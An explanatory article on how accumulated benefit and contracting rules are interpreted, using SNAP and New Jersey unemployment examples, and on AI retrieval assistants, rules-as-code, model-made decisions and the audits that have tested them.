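# Using AI to interpret accumulated government rules, and keeping people able to check the decisions

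## How programme rules pile up, and who applies them

Governments run their benefit and defence programmes by written rules. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies write regulations and guidance under them, offices compile manuals for their staff, and courts rule on what the texts mean. Older programmes have a great many of these accumulated rules, because people add rules far more often than they remove them. Officials use the rules for adjudication, which means applying them to the facts of one person's or one contract's case to decide it. Few officials can remember all of a programme's rules, and some agencies have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read them.

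The AI is usually a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text or code in response to written requests. Developers often add retrieval, which fetches passages from a store of documents and gives them to the model so that it answers from them. A system has a human in the loop if a person must take part before an automated result takes effect.

The problem is much older than AI tools, and unemployment insurance in the United States is a good example. Congress created the programme in the Social Security Act of 1935. Federal law sets conditions, and each state writes its own programme within them and pays the benefits. States and territories now run 53 versions, which differ in ways that are easy to miss. Evermore (2023), in *New Jersey’s Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance*, gives the example of two states that both offer 26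 weeks of benefit. One pays for 26 separate weeks, while the other grants a total of 26 times the weekly amount, which lasts longer if the claimant does some part-time work.

### One requirement, layer by layer

A person drawing unemployment benefit, for example, must be available for work. This requirement starts in two federal statutes, the Social Security Act of 1935 and the Federal Unemployment Tax Act. Statutes leave a lot open, and agencies fill the gaps with regulations, which are binding rules made under a statute's authority. The U.S. Department of Labor issued the federal regulation on this point, *Unemployment Compensation* (2007), seventy-two years after the Social Security Act, and it applies to every state's programme. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations for Eligibility for Unemployment Compensation* (2023), it takes up six sections, including one on ability to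 work and another on availability.

New Jersey's own statute requires claimants to be able to work, available for work and actively seeking it. A separate section makes an exception for people who will take only part-time work, if their claim is based on part-time employment. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Limiting availability to less than full-time work* repeats that exception and adds three conditions. The claimant must have earned enough in part-time jobs during the "base year" (roughly, the year before the claim) to qualify on those wages. The local labour market must have enough part-time work to justify the restriction. The claimant must also be available for enough hours a week to earn at least the weekly benefit.

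Guidance and manuals sit below the regulations. Guidance explains how an agency reads the rules, and manuals turn that reading into steps for staff. These layers change fastest. Evermore reports that during the pandemic, New Jersey's officials had to carry out dozens of guidance updates after only two changes in the law.

Claimants see almost none of this, only a form. The old question, whether they were "able and available" for work, confused people in every state, and New Jersey replaced it with "Can you start full-time work immediately?" The new question is much clearer, but a part-timer whom the exception protects would truthfully answer no, so a later question or an agent has to establish whether the exception applies.

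*Cordova v. Board of Review* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division case, involved all the layers. In April 2017 a nurse cut her hours from forty a week to sixteen on her doctor's advice, and in May she claimed benefit for some of the lost wages. The part-time exception didn't help her, though she was now working part time, because it depends on the base year, which in her case was 2016, when she had worked full time. Rulings from 1961 and 2005 had already gone against claimants who restricted their own hours. She also lost on two other exceptions. One, for people who leave a job because its conditions aggravate an illness, requires undisputed medical evidence, and her doctor had written only that seven shifts a month was as much as she could tolerate. The other, for people in approved training, covers only those who are "otherwise eligible". The final ruling came nearly four and a half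 years after her claim, and the same court had already decided a separate appeal over the first seven weeks. The ruling isn't a precedent, so it doesn't add to the accumulated rules, but the next official with a similar case will have to find the same texts again.

### Four kinds of complexity

Accumulated rules are hard to use because of their volume, cross-references, exceptions and conflicts between layers. People who complain about complex rules usually mean the number of pages.

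The best-known figure for the volume of rules comes from New Jersey. *Asaro-Angelo defends Labor Department’s record at Senate hearing* (Fox, 2022) reports that on 10 March 2022 the state's labor commissioner spent more than three hours before senators angry about delayed claims. According to *New Jersey Labor Commissioner Robert Asaro-Angelo’s Prepared Remarks to the Senate Labor Committee*, he used props to show them 77 pages of rules for a state relief programme, 437 pages for a federal recovery fund, and "over 7,000 pages handed down to us by the federal government" for unemployment insurance. Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, has retold the story many times. She told WhoWhatWhy that he brought boxes labelled 7,119 pages, which she describes as the active regulations "in his state".

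The commissioner called the pages federal, while Pahlka calls them the state's. The commissioner probably knew what was in his own boxes, but he also had a motive to call them federal, because his defence that day was that federal policy was at fault. The state's own law can't account for much of the total, even though the New Jersey Department of Labor's *UI statute* runs past page 90. The figure of 7,119 pages gives a fair idea of scale but doesn't measure it well, because neither of them said how many pages repeat, amend or merely explain others.

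Rules on that scale can leave even experienced staff unsure of their work. In July 2020, a colleague of Pahlka's sat beside a claims processor in a California office with a backlog of 1.3 million claims. He kept stopping to check rules and apologising that he was the new guy. When she asked how long he had worked there, he said 17 years, and that the people who really knew the job had been there for 25 or more.

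Reading 7,119 pages at two minutes a page takes about six working weeks. Keeping them in your head is harder, because federal rules for the programme changed about 30 times in two years by Asaro-Angelo's count, or once every three and a half weeks. Federal regulation as a whole is far larger. Crews (2024), a critic of regulation, told Congress that the Code of Federal Regulations ran to 188,000 pages. That total can keep growing even when agencies issue fewer rules each year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) counted 2,441 final federal rules in 2025, down from 3,248 the year before.

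Cross-references add to what people must read to apply a rule. Under one sentence of *Able to Work* in the Illinois Administrative Code, a person counts as able to work to the full extent that the February 2007 version of the federal regulation permits, except where published Illinois case law holds otherwise. Anyone applying that sentence needs the right version of the regulation and every relevant court decision in the state. Cross-references can also be wrong. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a gambling statute that referred to rules on tax reporting but gave the chapter number for wagering taxes, an error that reached the US Supreme Court.

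Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Active search for work*, a claimant in approved training need not look for a job unless the training stops for more than four weeks. In a case before the New Jersey Appellate Division, a claimant sought the law's protection for victims of domestic violence. The dispute, which went to a third hearing, depended partly on whether the mother of her grandchildren counted as a "household member".

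Layers of rules can also conflict. In May 2020, more than 40,000 New Jersey claimants a week were wrongly answering a question on the form they had to file weekly to stay eligible. The state's programmers wrote a process to clear them automatically. Late in 2021, the US Department of Labor made the state stop using it because an agent had to handle each such answer personally before payment. Eligible claimants gave the wrong answer more than 2 million times during the pandemic, so the requirement meant human review on a very large scale. Asaro-Angelo blamed it for a rise in calls to his office while claims were falling.

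The volume of rules and the cross-references between them defeat people because people tire and forget. A reader with unlimited time and memory would find them tedious but could certainly get past them, so these are the difficulties where the case for using a machine is clearest.

Some exceptions need only arithmetic, such as working out that the nurse's base year was 2016, while others need judgement, such as deciding whether a doctor's letter proves enough. The New Jersey Administrative Code's definition of "suitable work" has both kinds in one section. It sets a wage test for certain job offers at eighty percent of the claimant's average weekly wage, which is a simple calculation. It also lists risk to "health, safety and morals", physical fitness, prior training and commuting distance, which an official must judge for each claimant. Officials would still have to make those judgements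 if the rule book were cut to ten pages. A search can find conflicts between layers of rules, but someone with authority must decide which layer prevails. In New Jersey the federal department had that authority, because a state that strays too far risks losing its ability to pay any benefits.

### Why rules stay

Pahlka told WhoWhatWhy that rules pile up because "you add and add and you never subtract." The legislature and the federal department add rules, and so do the courts each time they set a binding precedent.

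Most of the additions had a decent reason. Dave Guarino, who built an online service for food benefit applications in California, went through the reasons with McKenzie in *Decisions Nobody Made, policy edition, with Dave Guarino*. The benefit was SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly called food stamps. Its online application in 18 California counties had 211 questions, according to a 2014 review. The programme has a simple aim, which is to help people buy food when they don't have enough money for it, but "enough money" has to be defined. Leaving the definition to each official's discretion invites bias and corruption, so the programme needs objective standards. Each standard needs its own questions, such as how much applicants earned in the last 30 days, whether they expect more in the next 30, and whether they have any savings. Lawmakers didn't want to punish people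 for working, so earned income counts for less. They made students ineligible to avoid supporting well-off ones at Harvard, then added exceptions because they did want to help poor students.

New Jersey's part-time rule has a similar justification. Workers in the state pay into the fund along with their employers, and without the exception, someone who had only ever worked part time could contribute for years and then count as unavailable for work. Each of the rule's three conditions guards against a kind of abuse, so it is hard to identify any part that should be removed.

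That is why Chaudhri and colleagues treat accumulation as a problem of the whole stock of rules. Each new rule may be modest, but people have to live with all of them, much as programmers live with years of quick fixes in old software. The paper also suggests why agencies don't remove old rules. Critics punish an agency for harm it visibly allowed, but rarely for projects it delayed or prevented. The argument is about business regulation, but it applies fairly well to benefits, since audits find overpayments and miss applicants who gave up at question 140.

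No one in the chain has the job of refusing, either. Guarino described the contractor who only copies the paper form online, the form's designers who only check it against federal requirements, and the policy staff above them who only interpret what Congress passed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* (2025), Pahlka said that people in the bureaucracy are "always waiting to be sued" and that their superiors hold them to procedure more than to results. Evermore found that offices can keep convoluted wording that the law doesn't require, simply because they believe it does.

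Pahlka used to think that showing people how foolish a rule was would be enough to get rid of it. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, she now says there are "constituencies for every dumb thing", and that legislators often settle on rules because they can't agree on a goal. One legislator might want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another wants it to hold down costs. Both can vote for the same procedure, which the agency then has to follow. She points out that the federal government once routinely pruned its rules, through a practice of the Eisenhower years called "work simplification", but that the habit lapsed.

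Starting again from scratch has its own risk. Guarino gives the example of the 2020 emergency unemployment programme, which was new and so lacked the defences that older programmes build up over years of handling cases their designers didn't foresee. Some of those 7,119 pages probably contain defences of this kind, and a reader can't always tell them from the unnecessary ones.

### Who applies the rules

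The caseworker is the first person to apply the rules to a claim, gathering the facts of a benefit case and either deciding it or preparing the decision. Unemployment offices usually call this person a claims agent. Part of the job is close to arithmetic, such as checking whether the claimant earned enough to qualify. The agent also has to determine why the job ended, whether the claimant is able and available to work and, in New Jersey, which of 20 types of claim it is. Supervisors usually take the cases that agents can't settle. New Jersey has few agents for its number of claimants, with each serving about 4,500 in 2019 and 9,600 in 2020. According to the state's Department of Labor, claims-processing staff fell from the equivalent of 272 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 241 in fiscal 2024.

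Besides interpreting the rules, agents struggle to verify the facts of a claim. The Niskanen Center's *How states can improve UI eligibility verification* puts the improper payment rate in state unemployment programmes at 15.9 percent in 2024, and gives as a key reason that agencies often can't verify a claimant's eligibility before paying. Even an agent who knew all 7,119 pages of rules would need the employer to confirm why the job ended.

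A claimant who disagrees can appeal. In New Jersey an appeals examiner, who does the work of a judge, takes testimony by telephone and issues a decision for the Appeal Tribunal. A Board of Review can adopt or reverse it, and after that the claimant can go to court. The nurse went through every stage. The court accepts the facts that the agency found if credible evidence supports them, and it follows the agency's reading of the law unless that reading is plainly unreasonable. What the agent and the examiner write down early on therefore tends to stand, so it matters a good deal whether they found the right rule.

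The counterpart in defence is the contracting officer, who signs and manages contracts for the government. This official's case is a purchase or a supplier, and the rules cover how to run a competition, what a fair price is and, increasingly, which security controls a supplier must have before it can handle military information.

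## What an AI system does with a body of rules

Caseworkers and contracting officers can give an AI system three different jobs. It can find and explain the rule that bears on a question, translate a set of rules into software that then does the calculating, or take the facts of one case and return the decision. Although people describe all three as using AI to read the rules, the jobs differ in when the meaning of a rule is decided and in what record a checker can look at afterwards.

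The differences are easier to see with a case in mind, so it's worth working one through by hand first.

### A SNAP case by hand

A couple in Oklahoma have three young children. One parent earns $700 a week before tax, and the family pays $1,500 a month for rent and utilities. Nobody in the household is elderly or disabled, they have almost no savings, and they don't qualify automatically through another programme. How much should they get in SNAP benefits?

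The method is in eCFR's *Income and deductions*, the income section of the federal SNAP regulation. The amounts change every October. Those for October 2026 to September 2027 are in *SNAP* (2026), a memo the U.S. Department of Agriculture sent to the states in August.

The office first multiplies the family's weekly pay by 4.3, following the State of Oklahoma's *converting to monthly income*, to get a monthly income of $3,010. The gross income limit for a household of five is $4,191 (130 percent of the poverty level), so the family passes the first test. The office then deducts 20 percent of earnings, leaving $2,408, and a standard deduction of $268, leaving $2,140. The family can also deduct housing costs above half of that remainder, up to a cap of $769. Half is $1,070, and the family's housing costs exceed that by $430, so it can deduct the full $430.

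That leaves a net income of $1,710, which is below the limit of $3,224. Households on SNAP are expected to spend 30 percent of their net income on food, which here is $513. The maximum allotment for five people is $1,217, so the family gets the difference, $704 a month.

Now suppose the mother's sister gives the family $200 in cash every month. They have agreed to pay her back when they can afford to, but nobody has written this down. The regulation excludes all loans from income, including "loans from private individuals", so if the money is a loan, the benefit stays at $704. But the regulation also counts any direct payment of money "which can be construed to be a gain or benefit", and money with no repayment date looks a lot like a gift. If it is a gift, all $200 counts as income, because the 20 percent deduction is only for earnings. The extra income also raises the halfway mark for the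 shelter deduction by $100, which cuts that deduction by $100. The family's net income therefore rises by $300, and their benefit falls by $90.

| Monthly amounts | $200 treated as a loan | $200 treated as a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $3,010 | $3,210 |
| Less 20% of earnings | $602 | $602 |
| Less standard deduction | $268 | $268 |
| Income before shelter deduction | $2,140 | $2,340 |
| Less shelter costs above half of that | $430 | $330 |
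| Net income | $1,710 | $2,010 |
| 30% of net income | $513 | $603 |
| SNAP benefit | $704 | $614 |

The two readings differ by $1,080 over a year, and a competent caseworker could defend either. (If the sister paid the landlord directly, a third paragraph of the regulation, which gives almost exactly that example, would exclude her money from income.) Someone has to find out what the sisters agreed and then decide whether a promise that loose counts as a loan, because more arithmetic won't settle the question.

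### Finding and explaining a rule

The caseworker might ask an AI assistant whether money from a relative counts as income. Most such assistants work by retrieval. A developer first splits the policy manual into short chunks and converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest chunks and pastes them into the request. A tool that looks for outdated rules to cut does much the same across the whole rule book.

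The developer also writes standing instructions. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) includes those for a SNAP assistant based on Indiana's manual. They tell the model to introduce itself as a SNAP policy expert, rely on the manual, and indicate the source of a quotation "if possible". They also require answers about eligibility or benefit changes to carry a disclaimer that they may not be entirely accurate.

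The search and the summary both shape what the rule appears to mean, though neither looks like a legal decision. If the search returns the paragraph on loans and misses the one on gains and benefits, the assistant will tell the caseworker that borrowed money doesn't count. Every word will be accurate, but the caseworker will never learn that there was a second reading. The summary can mislead the caseworker in the same way by dropping a condition to keep the answer short.

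The caseworker still makes the decision. If the agency keeps the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, a supervisor can check the answer against the cited page of the manual. This works well for catching misquotations but badly for catching omissions, because a citation leads only to what the search found.

### Turning rules into code

Rules as code means writing a programme's rules as software that computes the same result every time from the same facts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines it more strictly, beginning with "an official version of rules". Most benefit software doesn't meet that definition, because legal authority lies with the manual, not the program. The public usually can't read the program's code. According to the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, no US government agency made its eligibility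 code open source.

People were writing law as code decades before language models existed. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces the practice to 1986, when Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language built for logical rules. Governments took this up much later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates New Zealand's "Better Rules" programme to 2018, the year Denmark began requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready". French tax officials have coded parts of their tax law in the language Catala. In 2020 New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool.

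People did this kind of work by hand. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the bottleneck to the shortage of people fluent in both law and logic. The hope is that a language model can write the first draft for experts to correct.

Whoever does the drafting has to list the facts that the program needs, write out the conditions and exceptions, store the amounts where staff can update them each October, and test the result on cases with known answers. The core of the Oklahoma calculation takes four lines:

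```
adjusted = 0.80 * earnings + other_income - standard_deduction
shelter  = min(max(housing_costs - adjusted / 2, 0), shelter_cap)
net      = adjusted - shelter
benefit  = max_allotment - 0.30 * net
```

Leaving aside rounding, the minimum benefit and a few special cases, these lines are correct. But they don't settle how to treat the sister's $200, which depends on what goes into `other_income`. If the online form has a box for "gifts and other money you receive", the family will probably enter the $200 there. If the form adds "do not include loans", they probably won't. Whoever words that question chooses, perhaps without noticing, the interpretation for every family that fills in the form.

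Vague words in a rule force the same kind of choice. Under eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, people who live together form one household if they "customarily" buy food and prepare meals together. (Spouses count together regardless, as do parents and their children under 22.) A program needs a definite answer for, say, two flatmates who cook together at weekends. The programmer could leave it to the applicants, set a threshold such as half of all meals, or send the case to a caseworker. Each state may adopt its own policy for situations the regulation doesn't clearly address, as long as it applies that policy consistently. A threshold could therefore be lawful, but someone with authority to make policy should set it.

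Even the multiplier that converts weekly pay to monthly income varies by state. Mass Legal Services' *How does DTA calculate my income for each month?* gives the Massachusetts figure as 4.333, while Oklahoma uses 4.3. All else equal, Massachusetts would count the family's monthly income as $23.10 higher and pay about $8 less in SNAP. A model trained on more of one state's documents than another's could easily put the wrong number in a draft, and nobody would spot the error from a single payment.

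The main advantage of writing rules as code is that a reviewer can find the line that sets a given number. The reviewer can also change one fact and run the program again to see what happens. An agency can test a proposed change on its entire caseload before adopting it. If a family complains about a decision from last March, staff can rerun the version of the program used then.

Checkers can also test code without knowing the right answer to any one case, by comparing its answers across related cases. A rise in rent, with nothing else changed, should never reduce the benefit. An extra dollar of wages should reduce the Oklahoma family's SNAP benefit by 36 cents. Programmers call this metamorphic testing. Padhye proposed it in 2024 for language models that reason about statutes, and *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes a 2026 project that used it to find and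 repair faults in machine-written tax software.

Newer designs try to keep the code close to the legal text. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a model translates each provision into a template with separate parts for whether the provision applies, whether someone complied with it, and what legal effect follows. One component writes the code, another checks it and sends it back for correction, and a third runs it on the facts of the case. The Wolfram paper similarly recommends that language models translate, formal systems verify and people adjudicate. It describes turning English into code without verification as unsafe.

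Formal verification can prove that a program never contradicts itself, or that no household falls through a gap between two conditions, but it can't establish whether the program classifies the sister's money correctly. A program that counts all informal family loans as gifts would pass every consistency test while underpaying thousands of people in the same way. Unlike a bad caseworker's mistakes, which happen one at a time, an error in the code affects every case it covers from the day it goes live. A correction also applies everywhere at once, but someone has to find the error first.

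### Asking the model for the decision

In the third job, the model replaces both the caseworker's reading of the rules and the program. Someone gives it the family's circumstances and the rules, or a search supplies the rules, and it returns an amount with an explanation. A sensible developer would have it use a calculator for the arithmetic, but the model still interprets the rules while generating its answer. It might write "the $200 is a gift" as one step among many, or it might just include the $200 in the total, in which case nobody would know there had been a choice.

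The answer may also vary. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same facts could produce $704 on Monday and $614 on Tuesday. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small changes in wording can still affect the answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models give different factual answers depending on how the user writes. Its tests included questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits. The Digital Benefits Network also warns that its prompts may produce different responses in future because companies keep updating their models. An agency that wanted to rerun a decision from last March might find that the model it used no longer exists.

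A model's explanation is less helpful than it looks, because the model generates its reasons the same way it generates everything else, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason produced the result. The answer might cite the right paragraph and set out a calculation when the result really depended on the wording of the caseworker's note. A program doesn't have this problem, because the line that calculated the number is the reason for the number. Human caseworkers do have it, since people also write justifications after making up their minds, but a hearing examiner can question a caseworker under oath about what she knew and when.

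Real rules can support conflicting results. Suppose the working parent earned $200 in overtime in the month before applying. The State of Connecticut's manual instructs staff to leave out "nonrecurring overtime" because it isn't typical income. The State also instructs them, in the same manual, to average wages when hours are inconsistent, which would count the overtime and cost the family $72 a month. The New Jersey Administrative Code treats the last 30 days' income as an indicator of future income, unless changes have occurred or the office can anticipate them. A model could include or exclude the overtime and cite a real rule either way, and a checker who only followed the citation would approve either result.

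California counties must send a notice explaining the legal basis for each SNAP decision, and that notice is often the only justification anyone outside the agency can see. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes encoding the eligibility rules as logic and testing the notices against them, with facts taken from the state's published appeal decisions. This is a good use of code because it can expose a stated reason that wouldn't legally support the outcome, though it can't establish that a legally sound reason was the real one.

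### The Georgetown experiments

*AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from a Georgetown University team, tested several of these jobs on real policy manuals. Its four experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in Alaska, California, Georgia, Michigan, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Texas. The work ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and used models that are now outdated. The team used GPT-4o through its programming interface, and ChatGPT and Gemini in the browser, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

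The team first asked all three models about eligibility without giving them any documents. Some questions were general, such as who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas. Others were about specific cases, such as whether someone with a given income qualified for SNAP in Alaska. Two people who were not experts in state policy scored the answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, and between 2.8 and 3.0 for completeness. When a question asked for all of a programme's criteria at once, the completeness score fell to 2.0. Answers about a particular income scored lowest for being current, probably because income limits change every year.

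A score above 4 is a weaker result than it may seem, because a 4 on the team's scale meant only that an answer had more accurate, current and state-specific information than inaccurate, outdated or generic information. The wrong parts were often stated as confidently as the rest.

For the second experiment, the team gave GPT-4o the manuals themselves through retrieval. Gathering them took considerable work, because Georgia published each section as a separate file and California's Medicaid plan included scanned pages with revoked policy crossed out in pen. The model answered 19 prompts for each of six states in each programme, 228 in all. Accuracy scores for SNAP ranged from 4.16 in California to 4.84 in Alaska, and for Medicaid from 4.32 in Pennsylvania to a perfect 5 in California.

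Completeness was much worse, ranging from 1.74 to 3.16 for SNAP and from 2.26 to 2.95 for Medicaid. The SNAP average across the six states was about 2.4, while the same model had scored 2.7 without any documents. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but giving the model the manual clearly didn't make it thorough. When asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, it first gave an age range of 53 to 59, then listed already receiving SNAP as a requirement. The search had evidently retrieved a passage about a narrower group, and the model presented it as the general rule. Other answers mixed up the criteria for different groups, or gave recent policies too much weight and missed older ones that still applied.

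This pattern of errors is a problem for a benefit office because accurate but incomplete answers usually leave out an exception, and people in unusual circumstances qualify through exceptions.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules that the team had drawn up by hand, with slots for things like income limits and citizenship requirements. The team reported results for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without documents, the model did well on rules that are the same across the country but got every income and asset limit wrong in all three states. With retrieval, it got nearly everything right. One of its few errors was the certification period (how long a household can go before the office reviews its case) for Georgia. The relevant text wasn't in the document store, so the model answered from the passages it did have, without flagging the gap.

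Retrieval also required a compromise on the length of extracts. Longer extracts from the manuals were more likely to contain the right detail, but the model was also more likely to miss it among the other text. Sometimes the parts of a single rule were scattered across several sections, which is unsurprising given how the manuals developed.

Finally, the team asked GPT-4o to write a Python program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. It supplied the right policy excerpt and tried three ways of asking:

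- A simple request produced a program that ran but was unstable. It could crash when it looked for the applicant's school status, which it had never asked for.
- A detailed request, with instructions on inputs, exceptions and testing, gave the best result. The output was still only partly correct, and the program had age limits and other thresholds written into its logic, where they would be hard to update.
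- A request in stages, from summary to outline to program, produced code that didn't run at all. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who were medically unfit or caring for a young child. The outline then exempted every caretaker, whoever they cared for.

The researchers expected the staged approach to reduce errors, but each stage added more. The crash is the least worrying of these faults, since no one would put a program that crashes into service. The caretaker mistake would have exempted people for years without anyone noticing. A policy expert could have seen it in the outline, which was close to plain English, but the team had no test cases written by policy experts and had to judge the programs by reading them.

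### What has changed since

The team published its prompts, answers and scoring guides so that others could repeat the tests on newer models. Its scores don't measure the systems an agency could buy in late 2026. Some of the failures are probably rare now. A current model can run the program it has written, read the error message and fix the missing variable. It can also take in far more of a manual at once, so choosing the length of extracts involves less of a compromise.

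Other failures have less to do with the model. If the document store lacks the page on certification periods, a better model might notice the gap, but it still couldn't get Georgia's current rule from that store. Better coding also won't reveal what two sisters meant by "when we can afford to".

Comparisons with human work are mixed. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-4, now an old model, in which evaluators rated 60 percent of its structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than ones made by hand, and the rest as worse. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that the rules its system extracted from policy documents aligned closely with human baselines. It also warns that vague or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules, that time limits may not fit its format, and that a model can produce a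 rule that is plausible but wrong. For explaining rules to staff, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. That condition matters because caseworkers who need a chatbot's help may not be able to tell whether its answer is accurate.

All these comparisons depend on what counts as the right answer. If the same team reads the statute, writes the answer key and grades the model, a misreading can go unnoticed. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* takes a better approach. It checks machine-derived rules on which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized against records from outside the system. The test includes transitional provisions, which govern when a new rule replaces an old one and are a common source of mistakes.

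A benefit agency could do something similar with its past decisions, especially those that a second official has reviewed. It would learn a good deal about how well the model handles income limits, deductions and dates, but less about how well it handles cases like the sister's $200. Caseworkers probably decided those cases inconsistently, so the agency would have to decide how to interpret the rule before it could mark the model right or wrong.

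## AI in benefit decisions

According to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), US state agencies have adopted AI for benefit work in three waves. Fraud detection came first, then chatbots that answer claimants' questions, and most recently tools that help officials decide claims. In nearly every case the agency says that a person makes the decision, but the tools differ considerably in how much of the work they leave to that person. Agencies have also been much quicker to announce what a tool caught than how often it was wrong.

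### Advice to claimants

A chatbot on an unemployment website takes a typed question and returns an answer or a link. The claimant, not an official, acts on the response, sometimes by deciding not to apply. Nearly three-quarters of states had launched chatbots by mid-2020, when callers in Florida and Wyoming were reporting waits of eight hours or more. Most of these chatbots could only match a question to a prewritten answer.

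Ho and colleagues found unemployment chatbots in 26 states and asked each one three questions, most recently in July 2025. Fourteen gave useful explanations of how to file a claim, and eight explained which documents to have ready. Only six gave a relevant answer about whether someone who quits for health reasons can claim benefits.

Some of the failures came from systems that officials had praised. Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99 percent of the time, but it couldn't answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot had won a national innovation award but answered none of the three questions. New Jersey's responded to the documents question with a statement that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which a worried reader could take to mean there was nothing left to claim.

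Chatbots in Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi and South Dakota appeared to run on language models and did much better, so the researchers gave those five another eleven questions. Indiana's got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's six and South Dakota's three. Mississippi's gave two partly wrong answers. All five handled questions about why a job ended well. None agreed when the researchers insisted that anyone unhappy with their boss could quit and still collect benefits, though Florida's only replied, "Thank you. What else can I help you with today?"

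The chatbots did badly at arithmetic and dates. Florida's correctly stated that a claimant must have earned at least one and a half times their wages in their best quarter, but then decided that $7,000 was too little for someone who earned $3,000 in that quarter, when the rule required only $4,500. South Dakota's gave a person who was out of work from October 2018 to January 2019 a base year that ran until June 2019, long after the job had ended. A few lines of ordinary code can do these calculations correctly every time.

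The audit was small, and a current model would rarely make a mistake with $7,000 and $4,500. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the chatbots that states run in 2026. It's also hard to say whether a telephone agent would do better. The IRS has used test calls to measure the accuracy of its help line since the 1980s, and the share of correct answers to tax law questions had reached 91.4 percent by 2023. Unemployment agencies have no such system, and they often put their newest staff on the phones. But the chatbots also give personal answers, such as telling a user that their earnings don't qualify, and the U.S. Department of Labor reserves such advice for civil servants hired on merit.

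Newer projects follow the same pattern. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and work in New Hampshire using Google's Gemini model to make it simpler to submit information for an unemployment claim. Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are piloting an assistant for caseworkers. According to Government Executive (2026), a caseworker who asks how a change in a client's income affects benefits gets a plain answer with cited sources and suggested next steps. The tool explains policy, but the caseworker still decides eligibility.

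### The price of a payment error

Most of the SNAP tools that come closer to the decision are a response to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US budget law of July 2025. The law makes states pay part of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6 percent or more. Officials estimate this rate, the share of benefit money overpaid or underpaid, from reviewed cases. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) gives the national rate for fiscal 2025 as 10.6 percent, or more than $10 billion.

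Very little of that is fraud. Kelly Cantrelle, who oversees SNAP in Nevada, told The Nevada Independent that human error is the cause nine times out of ten, and that few people who get a raise think first of calling their caseworker.

Under the new rule, a state with an error rate below 6 percent pays no share of SNAP benefits. Other states pay 5, 10 or 15 percent, and the top share applies to error rates above 10 percent. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* (2026) puts the state's rate at about 6.5 percent in fiscal 2025. Getting below 6 percent would save Nevada about $50 million a year, while an equally large improvement from 7.5 to 7 percent would presumably save nothing. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* cites a Brookings Institution finding that 35 states would owe a share based on their 2025 rates.

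The payments begin in October 2027, and for the first year states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates. Both fiscal years had ended by October 2026, so a tool bought since then can't reduce the first year's payments.

The rate also covers only households that receive SNAP, so it counts underpayments but not wrongful refusals. A separate measure tracks those refusals, but it does not carry the same financial penalty. The Oklahoma family of five from the worked example, whose benefit was $704 or $614 depending on how an official classed the sister's $200, illustrates this imbalance.

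| What the state does | Mistake | Amount in the payment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $614 to a family owed $704 | $90 too little | $90 |
| Pays $704 to a family owed $614 | $90 too much | $90 |
| Pays $704 to a family owed nothing | $704 too much | $704 |
| Refuses a family owed $704 | $704 too little | $0 |

An official who can't tell whether the money was a loan can therefore safely ask for written proof and close the case if none arrives. Wrongful refusals are already common. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 states handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly or without adequate notice. A bad notice doesn't mean that the family was eligible, so the share of wrong outcomes must be smaller. In Arizona, the head of the responsible agency acknowledged that some people who had lost their benefits were probably eligible (Fischer, 2026, *Some people who lost SNAP benefits may have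 been eligible*).

In the Stateline report *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties*, Vollers found that Republican proposals in the states mostly involved checking households more often. Agencies can do that without AI, but if a state judges an AI tool only by the payment error rate, the tool could turn away eligible families and still look like a success.

Congress also gave states with particularly high error rates up to two extra years before they must pay, as *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out. A state just under the cut-off for that delay would have been better off with a higher error rate. The paper comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that campaigns against the cuts.

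### Choosing which cases to review

Nevada has bought software that ranks existing SNAP cases by risk. Each month it scores the state's benefit determinations by how likely an error is and how much money is involved, and caseworkers investigate the highest-ranked cases. SAS (2026), which sells the software, says caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the software's first two months.

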